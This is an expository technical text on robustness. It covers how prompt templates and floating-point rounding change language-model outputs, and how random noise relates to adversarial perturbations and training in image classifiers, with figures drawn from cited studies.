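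One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When it scored answers by comparing option probabilities, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged the answers against the correct ones. The average correlation between the model rankings from two templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the problem is rigid scoring, not automatic scoring in general.

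A language model used as a judge could itself be sensitive to its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same ten questions with two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets for eight of the ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. But choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people and that a different judge gave almost the same results.

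Their own human check shows the limits of the objection. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, that share was 48%. One differing answer out of 12 is enough to put a question in the 27%, so between about 2% and 14% of all answers differed in correctness from the majority for their question.

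In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested 61 instructions on 10 models that handle images or video and found accuracy deviations of up to 15%. For the two models they checked by hand, the scoring program read more than 99% of answers correctly, so rigid scoring can't explain much of the variation in those two. However, some of the instructions change more than the wording. One has the model act as a careless student, and another gives option A a 25% chance of being correct. After the researchers dropped the most extreme results, accuracy with the simplest instruction was within two points of the average over the instructions in 20 of 26 comparisons.

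Scoring can also hide sensitivity. Hua and colleagues found that comparing option probabilities exaggerated it, but in Sadrieh's experiments the same kind of scoring showed a smaller gap between templates than scoring the text the models wrote. Sadrieh argues that the correct option only has to be slightly more probable than the others to be scored as right, even if the model would write something quite different. The results may conflict because the two studies used different models and Sadrieh had trained his on similar tasks. Sadrieh's main score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it can penalise a correct answer that uses other words.

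The objection therefore accounts for much of the variation in total scores and rankings, possibly including some of what Su and colleagues found. It doesn't account for the changes in individual answers, which matter most to someone who asks a question once.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A language model's answer can change even when the prompt stays the same, and how often this happens depends on how coarsely the computer rounds. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1, so between 1 and 2 it can store only multiples of 1/128. FP16 keeps ten digits and FP32 keeps 23.

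Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds to 1.0078, the nearest value it can store. If the computer instead adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, each sum rounds to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

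A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into parts, compute the parts at the same time and then combine the results. The software chooses the split for speed, and its choice can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is the number of requests handled together. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that this process is not random, because the computer does the same additions in the same order when the input and batch size are the same. But users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the result looks random to them.

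*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the machine processes it alone or in a batch. This happens even at temperature zero (greedy decoding), where the model always picks the highest-scoring token and many people expect identical results.

### How one token redirects an answer

Rounding error changes the text only when the probabilities of the two most likely tokens are close enough for the error to reverse their order. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

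The model chooses each new token from the text so far, so one different token can change everything after it, as happened with Jung and colleagues' altered pictures. A longer answer has more chances to change. If rounding had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each token, a 20-token answer would stay the same 98% of the time, but a 2,000-token answer only 14% of the time. An image classifier makes only one decision per input.

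Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two of the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The standard deviation of answer length averaged about 9,000 tokens in BF16. For the two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was less than 2 percentage points.

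The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's texts diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Different reasoning evidently led to the right answer about equally often, though gains and losses may again have cancelled out.

Changing the number format can alter a model's output as much as changing the machine. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran six models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

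### What the remedies do

Using FP32 throughout nearly solves the problem, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

Another approach is to fix the order of the additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how He and Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 with software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size. The software slowed matrix multiplications by about 20%, and the results could still differ between types of GPU. The paper presents a method that also gives identical results across GPU types.

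Du and Khan tried a fix that takes less compute, recomputing only the last layer in FP32 when the top two tokens had close scores. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

Fixing the order of additions makes a model's output repeatable for the same prompt, but it doesn't remove near ties between candidate next tokens, so adding a comma to the prompt can still change the answer.

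### Is this chaos?

Islam and colleagues describe the effect of rounding inside language models as chaotic. They worked in FP32 with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. What happened depended on the size of the change:

- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays identical to the last digit.
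- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors determine most of its effect.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and directions with a high gain in the Jacobian produce larger effects than directions with a low gain.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the constant regime ended at a change of about $10^{-10}$ in all 4,096 directions tested, even though the gains in those directions ranged from 615 to almost zero. The limit therefore depends on the spacing between the numbers the computer can store and hardly at all on the function the model learned. The regimes moved to larger changes with BF16 and to smaller ones with 64-bit numbers.

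At the smallest steps, the median gain was zero for both models. The mean gain for Llama-3.1-8B was 3.8 million on one set of prompts and 8.8 million on the other, while for GPT-OSS-20B it was a few hundred thousand. Islam and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture make GPT-OSS-20B more stable. But they ran it on a different kind of processor and with 10 prompts per set instead of 100, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

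Mean slopes in the millions come from dividing a rare, small jump by a very short step. If 1,000 steps each have a length of $10^{-13}$, and one of them moves the output by 0.0001 while the others leave it unchanged, the median slope is zero and the mean is a million. In the actual measurements, the model's last internal state moved over a whole series of steps by at most 0.0001 to 0.0003 in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, and by at most 0.015 in the fourth. The average margin between the top two tokens was between 0.5 and 1. In the first three combinations, the average and minimum margins were the same to four decimal places, so these movements hardly affected the choice of token.

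The researchers had to create a near tie to see the answer flip. In the three grids they tested around it, 15.4% to 16.3% of neighbouring pairs of points had different top tokens, compared with the 50% expected if each point were an independent coin toss. Each grid contained roughly 800 separate regions. The results therefore have some structure, but no one could predict them without running the exact calculation on the same machine.

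"Chaos" therefore fits the program better than it fits the learned function. Small differences can't grow indefinitely in a single pass, because the number of layers is fixed. With exact arithmetic and a gain of 615, a change of $10^{-10}$ would move the output by only about $6\times10^{-8}$. Generating a long answer is closer to chaos in the usual sense, because each token affects all later ones, but the large effect starts with a choice between two nearly tied tokens.

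Islam and colleagues also suggest that this instability explains why groups of cooperating models fail on 23–31% of tasks in other studies, but their experiments involve only single models and so don't test this. In ordinary use, the coarser rounding of BF16 is a greater concern than changes of $10^{-10}$. When Yuan and colleagues' model switched from "know" to "have", the two words' probabilities were almost six percentage points apart in the other run, so a flip can occur without anything close to the exact tie that Islam and colleagues constructed.

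## Does surviving random noise mean surviving an attack?

One low-compute way to test a classifier is to add random noise to an image a few thousand times and count how often the predicted class changes. The prediction can stay the same every time even though a deliberately chosen perturbation less than a tenth as long as the noise would change it. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains most of this gap.

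### The factor √d

Suppose the boundary between two answers is flat near an image $x$ and lies at a distance $r$. The best attack heads straight for it, along the unit vector $n$ at right angles to the boundary, and has length $r$. A perturbation of length $t$ in the direction $u$ crosses the boundary only if

$$t\,(u\cdot n)\ge r.$$

If $u$ is a random unit vector, its $d$ squared entries add up to 1 and no direction is favoured, so $(u\cdot n)^2$ averages $1/d$ and $|u\cdot n|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. Random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the best attack to reach the boundary, as with the random linear classifier described earlier. The factor is 388 for the image in that example and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. At that length, about one random perturbation in six crosses the boundary. Half of all random perturbations point away from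 the boundary and never cross it, however long they are.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved this gap for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They also gave an example in which a classifier with perfect accuracy has no protection against an attack. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ in the first class and darker by $a$ in the second. A linear classifier can't use the orientation of the line, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up all the pixels.

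The distance from the image to the decision boundary is $\sqrt d\,a$. With 100 by 100 pixels and $a=0.001$, this is 0.1, or 1% of the image's length. Darkening every pixel by just over 0.001 changes the answer from "vertical" to "horizontal", while random noise must be about as long as the image to do the same.

### Noise that is only partly adversarial

Between pure noise and a full attack lies a perturbation that an attacker can choose, but only within a limited set of directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyse the case where these directions form a random subspace with $m$ dimensions. The part of $n$ that lies inside the subspace has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the shortest successful perturbation there has a length of about

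$$\sqrt{\frac dm}\;r.$$

Setting $m=1$ gives the factor $\sqrt d$ for noise, and $m=d$ gives the full attack. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, and this longer perturbation may still be invisible in a photograph.

The formula fits trained networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers with subspaces of between $d/4$ and $d/100$ dimensions, and the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. In another test, they changed an image only by adding combinations of shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These combinations spanned about one in 228 of the image's dimensions, yet one too faint to see changed the classifier's answer to "pineapple".

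For a curved boundary, the theorem needs a limit on the curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the tightest bend. Over a distance $t$ along the boundary, the boundary can depart from a plane by about $\kappa t^2/2$. With $t=r\sqrt d$ the departure is $\kappa d r^2/2$, and the theorem's condition for pure noise keeps it below a tenth of $r$. For an ImageNet photograph, this requires a radius of curvature more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. The curvature measured in two-dimensional slices through one network was low enough for the theorem to apply with $m=d/1000$ random directions, far more than the single direction of pure noise.

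### Predicting the nearest error from the error rate

If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise also fixes the distance to the nearest error. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry has a component along $n$ that is Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A noisy copy of a correctly classified image lands on the wrong side when this component exceeds $r$. The error rate is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and

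$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this law to ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to ordinary images. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. For CIFAR-10, the typical length of this noise is $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

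The law also shows that passing a noise test guarantees little. If none of 1,000 noisy copies changes the answer, the true error rate may still be about 0.3%, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.27. If none of a million copies changes it, that distance rises to only 0.45, about 8% of the length of the noise.

To check the law on trained networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had an error rate of 1%. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in directions that increase the loss. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the noise level and the distance to the nearest error found were close to what would be expected if the boundary were flat. The search stopped at a distance of 1 and may have missed closer errors, but the agreement suggests that adversarial examples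 don't require strangely shaped boundaries.

One photograph of a panda from ImageNet shows the law at work. With $\sigma=0.08$, the noise had a length of about 31, and the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The law then predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. (The paper's CIFAR-10 example can't serve as a second check. Its printed error rate of 0.21% implies a distance of 0.11, not the printed 0.081, which would fit a rate of 2.1%.)

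When any wrong label counted as success, an attack on the same panda photograph needed a much smaller change, reaching "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. So either noise often makes the network label this panda an indri, or the boundary curves away from the photograph.

### What the theorem covers

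The fit for clean images is an observation about particular networks. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any network. It implies that if a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error equals this limit when the boundary is flat and cannot exceed it for any other shape. The five models they measured were already near the limit, so moving errors further from the noisy images would require fewer errors in noise.

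But the theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from noisy images, not from the clean one. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a length of about 5.54 with little variation, so about 1% of the noisy copies would be errors. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from the nearest error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean image would be 5.71 away, so no small attack on it could succeed. No real network is known to behave like this, but the example shows that noise errors alone don't prove a clean image vulnerable.

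Similar theorems show that for other simple distributions, such as points spread over a sphere, even a small set of errors must lie close to many points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

### Training changes both, but not equally

If noise errors and adversarial examples are linked, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues compared ordinary training with noise training, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and adversarial training, which replaces training images with attacked versions. Both methods increased the amount of noise a typical image could withstand and the distance to its nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

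They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C. These are the accuracies, averaged over five strengths:

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

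Adversarial training and noise training both helped greatly with noise and this type of blur, but made the networks much worse in fog and at low contrast. At the lowest contrast, accuracy fell from 86% to 55% with adversarial training and to 19% with noise training. So the link between the two kinds of robustness holds for noise but can fail for other ordinary changes.

An ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images correctly labeled 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% of those in the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of noisy images compressed as JPEGs. In one pair that looks nearly identical to a person, the label changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

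Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. At $\sigma=0.15$, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. By the law above, an error rate this high implies that there are errors nearby.

An adversarially trained classifier for MNIST digits did not fit this pattern. It resisted small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The network had apparently learned to turn every pixel black or white with a threshold, which removes small changes completely but lets larger noise push pixels across the threshold. The law does not apply because such a function is far from linear.

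Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing proposed defences with random noise. They tested several defences that had seemed to stop attacks but only hid the gradients attackers follow. None improved accuracy on noisy inputs.

### Noise ten times as long as the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, approached the question from the other side, asking how often noise would reveal a vulnerability that an attack had already found. Their first theorem concerns an image at a distance $r$ from a flat boundary. If the noise is spread evenly over a ball of radius $R\ge r$ around the image, the probability of a flip is at most

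$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a fixed ratio $R/r$, this falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. A tester who relies on noise may therefore need an astronomical number of samples to find a single flip. (Randomized smoothing also uses noisy copies, but it certifies the smoothed classifier and doesn't depend on finding rare flips of the original one.)

They split three datasets of small images into pairs of classes and trained a convolutional network on each pair. They also used two pretrained ImageNet classifiers. For every correctly classified image, they perturbed it in a straight line along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 lengths up to 5. If any of these changed the classification, they counted the image as attackable. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. The table shows the results for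 test images, and the first three rows give medians over the pairs of classes.

| Images | Values per image | Attackable | Any flip at 2× | Any flip at 5× | Any flip at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
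| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The last three columns show the share of attackable images that noise flipped, counting an image if even one of the 2,000 perturbations flipped it. Even by this generous count, noise twice as long as the attack almost never flipped an image. ImageNet photographs, which have the most dimensions, were the hardest to flip with noise, as the theorem suggests.

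Yet noise flipped the CIFAR-10 networks' predictions far more often than it would with a flat boundary. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the theorem's upper limit is about one flip in ten million samples, and the exact probability for a flat boundary is between one and two in 100 million. At that exact rate, 2,000 samples per image should produce at least one flip for about three images in 100,000. Noise flipped about 41% of the images, more than 10,000 times as many.

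### Why so many images flipped

The most likely reason is that the attacks weren't the smallest possible. Sutton and colleagues searched along only one direction per image, which they acknowledge gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. In their data, this bound is sometimes too high. For some pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, noise no larger than the attack changed the predicted class of up to 0.26% of the attackable test images, which would be impossible if the attack were the smallest perturbation that works.

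A modest overestimate would be enough. If the true distance were 0.62 times the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce at least one flip in 2,000 samples for about 44% of images. In other words, the attacks only need to be about 1.6 times too long. Ford and colleagues' law gives similar estimates for the two individual images that Sutton and colleagues show:

- For a picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 noisy copies flipped at ten times that length. The law puts the boundary at 0.61.
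- For an aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39, and four noisy copies flipped. The law puts the boundary at 0.20.

A repeated search such as PGD might well have found errors at these distances.

For ImageNet, the attacks would have to be about 12 times as long as necessary, which is implausible for most images. But only 1–3% of those images flipped, and some may have been near ties. The lengths tested were about 0.02 apart, so an image 0.001 from the boundary could be recorded as 0.02 away.

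Curvature is another possible reason. If the boundary curves around the image, noise that travels far sideways meets it sooner. For noise of length $t$, the boundary comes closer by about $\bar\kappa t^2/2$, where $\bar\kappa$ is the average curvature over all directions along the boundary. With $t=10r$, an average radius of curvature of $125r$ would bring the boundary from $r$ to $0.6r$. A bend this slight would be invisible in a picture of the boundary near the image.

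Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distances and curvature directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. With ten classes and perfectly flat boundaries, at most nine such directions could exist. The researchers found 50, with distances that grew slowly and smoothly, so boundaries come close in many directions and can't all be flat. This counts against Sutton and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary comes close in only one or a few directions. Still, 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available.

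At every boundary point Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinarily trained networks, it tended to curve away on average. That would make noise less effective than the flat calculation predicts, so curvature near the closest errors doesn't seem to explain the extra flips. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, which should make the flat calculation more accurate.

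Noise ten times as long as the attack also moves an image far from the points where anyone measured curvature. Sutton and colleagues didn't clip the noisy images to the valid range of pixel values, and the noise added to the cat image changed some values by more than 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks' training data contained no such inputs.

### Accuracy, margins and noise

A simpler model shows how a classifier can be highly accurate and stable in noise but still vulnerable to attack. Sutton and colleagues take two classes whose points fill overlapping balls of radius 1, with centres a small distance $2\epsilon$ apart, and a classifier that separates the classes with a plane halfway between the centres. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the dividing plane and about $\epsilon$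 from it.

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 3,072 dimensions, the classifier is wrong in at most about one in ten million cases. Yet a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 can flip the classification of nearly every point, whereas random noise of length 1 flips only about four in 100,000. The same perturbation can work for almost all points of a class because the direction to the plane is the same for all of them. As with the random linear classifier, this does not require a large Jacobian.

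The difference between attacks and noise disappears when the margin, the distance between typical points and the boundary, shrinks to zero. In the paper's second model, the classes fill two half-balls whose flat faces point towards each other across a gap of $2\epsilon$. When the gap is zero, a typical point lies only about $1/\sqrt d$ from the boundary, and noise of length $R$ moves it towards or away from the boundary by about $R/\sqrt d$. Both distances shrink at the same rate as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, so the probability that noise flips the classification settles at $\arctan(R)/\pi$. For noise of length 1, that is 25%. With a gap of $2\epsilon=0.2$ and 3,072 dimensions, the theorem limits it to about five in 100 million.

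A small margin can therefore keep a noise test from revealing that a classifier is easy to attack. With no margin, the classifier would fail the test quickly. This fits the near ties in earlier sections, which even tiny undirected changes could flip.

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images to see whether this would remove the vulnerability. They drew the noise uniformly from a cube or a ball, at three strengths each. The strongest cube noise changed pixel values by up to 1 in either direction. Over nine pairs of classes, training with this noise lowered the median test accuracy from 95.8% to 84.0% and raised the share of attackable images from 90.0% to 97.1%.

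That share is a coarse measure because it counts all attacks of length up to 5 equally. The average length of the attacks, again taking the median over pairs, fell from 0.83 to 0.59 with the weakest cube noise and rose to 1.05 with the strongest. The researchers suspect that lower accuracy explains part of this increase, because images near the boundary are the easiest to attack and drop out of the comparison once the network misclassifies them. Ford and colleagues had found a moderate benefit from noise training, but they used different networks and drew a new noise strength for each image, from zero up to a maximum.

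### One phenomenon or two?

Ford and colleagues conclude that errors on noisy inputs and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that a classifier's ordinary test errors and its adversarial errors don't occur in the same places, which suggests that Ford and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to all mistakes.

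Squiggles, a dataset built for the study, consists of artificial images that each show a curve, and a network was trained to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of hidden parameters and can compute the correct label for any parameter values. Changing the parameters until the correct label changes gives an estimate of how far an image is from the true boundary between the classes. The program can also generate almost unlimited data, and the network trained on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has.

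The network classified 98.75% of new images correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, and 53% of them lay within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary images. A person would also struggle to see many of those boundary crossings. A pixel attack with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The errors under attack occurred on both easy and hard images, and many were obvious to a person.

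The paper attributes this to the attacks leaving the data manifold, the set of images that the program can draw. Attacks on the hidden parameters instead always produced a valid curve, and when the correct label was recomputed, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The remaining errors tended to be closer to the true boundary.

Training the network with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.08$, which added slightly altered pixels to the training data, raised its accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors lay near the true boundary, much like ordinary test errors. PGD still caused far more errors than random noise of the same length.

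These results contradict the broad version of the claim but not the narrow one. Ford and colleagues link adversarial examples to errors *in noise*, and a noisy picture of a curve lies off the manifold just as an attacked one does. Their law also fits the outcome. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.15 would give an error rate of 3% in noise with $\sigma=0.08$, and closer boundaries would give more, so a network that learns to make almost no errors in this noise has to move most boundaries further away. Accuracy on clean images indicates almost nothing about errors in noise or adversarial examples.

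The Squiggles result may not carry over to photographs. Noise training worked much better on Squiggles than in Ford and colleagues' experiments, probably because the labels were exact and the data nearly unlimited. Kindermans and Staats also found that noise training gets harder as images grow. Accuracy under attack fell to 88.52% when they doubled the images' width and height and doubled the attack's length, which keeps the average change per pixel the same.

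Random noise also differs from the ordinary changes that cameras and software make, so it is a poor substitute for them in tests. Sutton and colleagues cite earlier findings that everyday image transformations can undo an attack, but their theory predicts that adding random noise to an attacked image rarely will. A network that tolerates independent noise in every pixel may still fail on coordinated changes such as compression, as the noise-trained classifier did on the JPEG files.

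## Does training against one kind of perturbation protect against the other?

Training an image classifier against adversarial attacks also makes its correct answers more stable under random noise, but training on random noise gives almost no protection against the attacks that researchers usually test. Both kinds of training can make a classifier less accurate on foggy or low-contrast images.

### What each method minimizes

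Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss $\mathcal L$ on unaltered images. Noise augmentation adds a random perturbation to the training images, so it minimizes the average loss under noise:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big].$$

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation within a size limit:

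$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so each training step runs an attack, often ten-step PGD, and updates the weights using the altered images the attack finds.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two objectives with a single number $q$:

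$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}[\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)^q]\big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

With $q=1$ this is the average loss under noise, and as $q$ grows it approaches the largest loss. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 99.9% of perturbations and 10 for the rest. The formula gives 0.11 for $q=1$, 5.0 for $q=10$ and 9.3 for $q=100$.

They measured this quantity on CIFAR-10 for perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 0.03:

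| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest average loss, but its loss barely rises with $q$ and is the lowest of the three from $q=100$ on. Testing with only random noise or only an attack would miss this crossover.

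The average is hard to estimate when $q$ is large because rare, high losses dominate it. For the ordinary network at $q=1{,}000$, 500 random perturbations per image gave an estimate of 1.2, while a sampler that follows the gradient towards high losses gave 5.0. Such a sampler takes too much computation for routine training. Rice and colleagues got promising results on MNIST but found CIFAR-10 much harder.

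### Ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead choose a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations that the network may get wrong. An image counts as a failure only if the network errs on more than that fraction:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf 1\Big[\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)>\rho\Big].$$

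This count has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. Finance uses the same quantity, the conditional value at risk, to describe the worst outcomes of an investment. It can be written as

$$\min_\alpha\;\Big\{\alpha+\tfrac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[(\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\},$$

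where $(t)_+$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example above with $\rho=0.01$, the worst 1% of perturbations have an average loss of 1.09, so the rare failures still have some influence. But the algorithm has to find them by random sampling. With 20 samples per image, a failure that covers 0.1% of perturbations shows up for only about 2% of images.

In high dimensions, robustness is much easier to achieve if the classifier may ignore even a tiny fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. For two classes that form round Gaussian clouds, Robey and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier loses accuracy of order at most $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho>0$, whereas the loss need not vanish for $\rho=0$. The factor of $\sqrt d$ from random noise explains this. In 3,072 dimensions, classifying correctly under 99% of the perturbations in a ball of radius $\gamma$ is as hard as resisting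 every attack of length up to about $0.04\gamma$. Because this radius is so small, meeting the requirement reduces clean accuracy only slightly but also gives little protection against attacks.

The CIFAR-10 experiments fit this. With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the probabilistically robust network correctly classified 93.8% of clean images, 93.8% of randomly perturbed ones and 0.7% of those attacked with PGD. The adversarially trained network scored 84.4%, 84.2% and 47.1%. On MNIST, the probabilistically robust network's accuracy under attack was higher than on CIFAR-10, at 26%, but adversarial training reached 94%.

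### Which method wins in noise?

*PRBench* compares 13 training methods across 229 trained models and seven datasets. It includes a hybrid method, AT-PR, based on an idea from Zhao (2025), *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. Standard adversarial training searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, which may lie in a very narrow region. AT-PR searches for the perturbation at the centre of the widest region of errors, since removing that region should reduce the share of perturbations that cause errors.

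These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two noise columns show how often images classified correctly when clean are still classified correctly under uniform noise. The attack is C&W (Carlini and Wagner). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
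| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Probabilistically robust | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 49.2% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 47.4% | 160 |

The probabilistically robust network scored 33% against a 20-step PGD attack but zero against C&W, so the PGD result probably overstated its protection.

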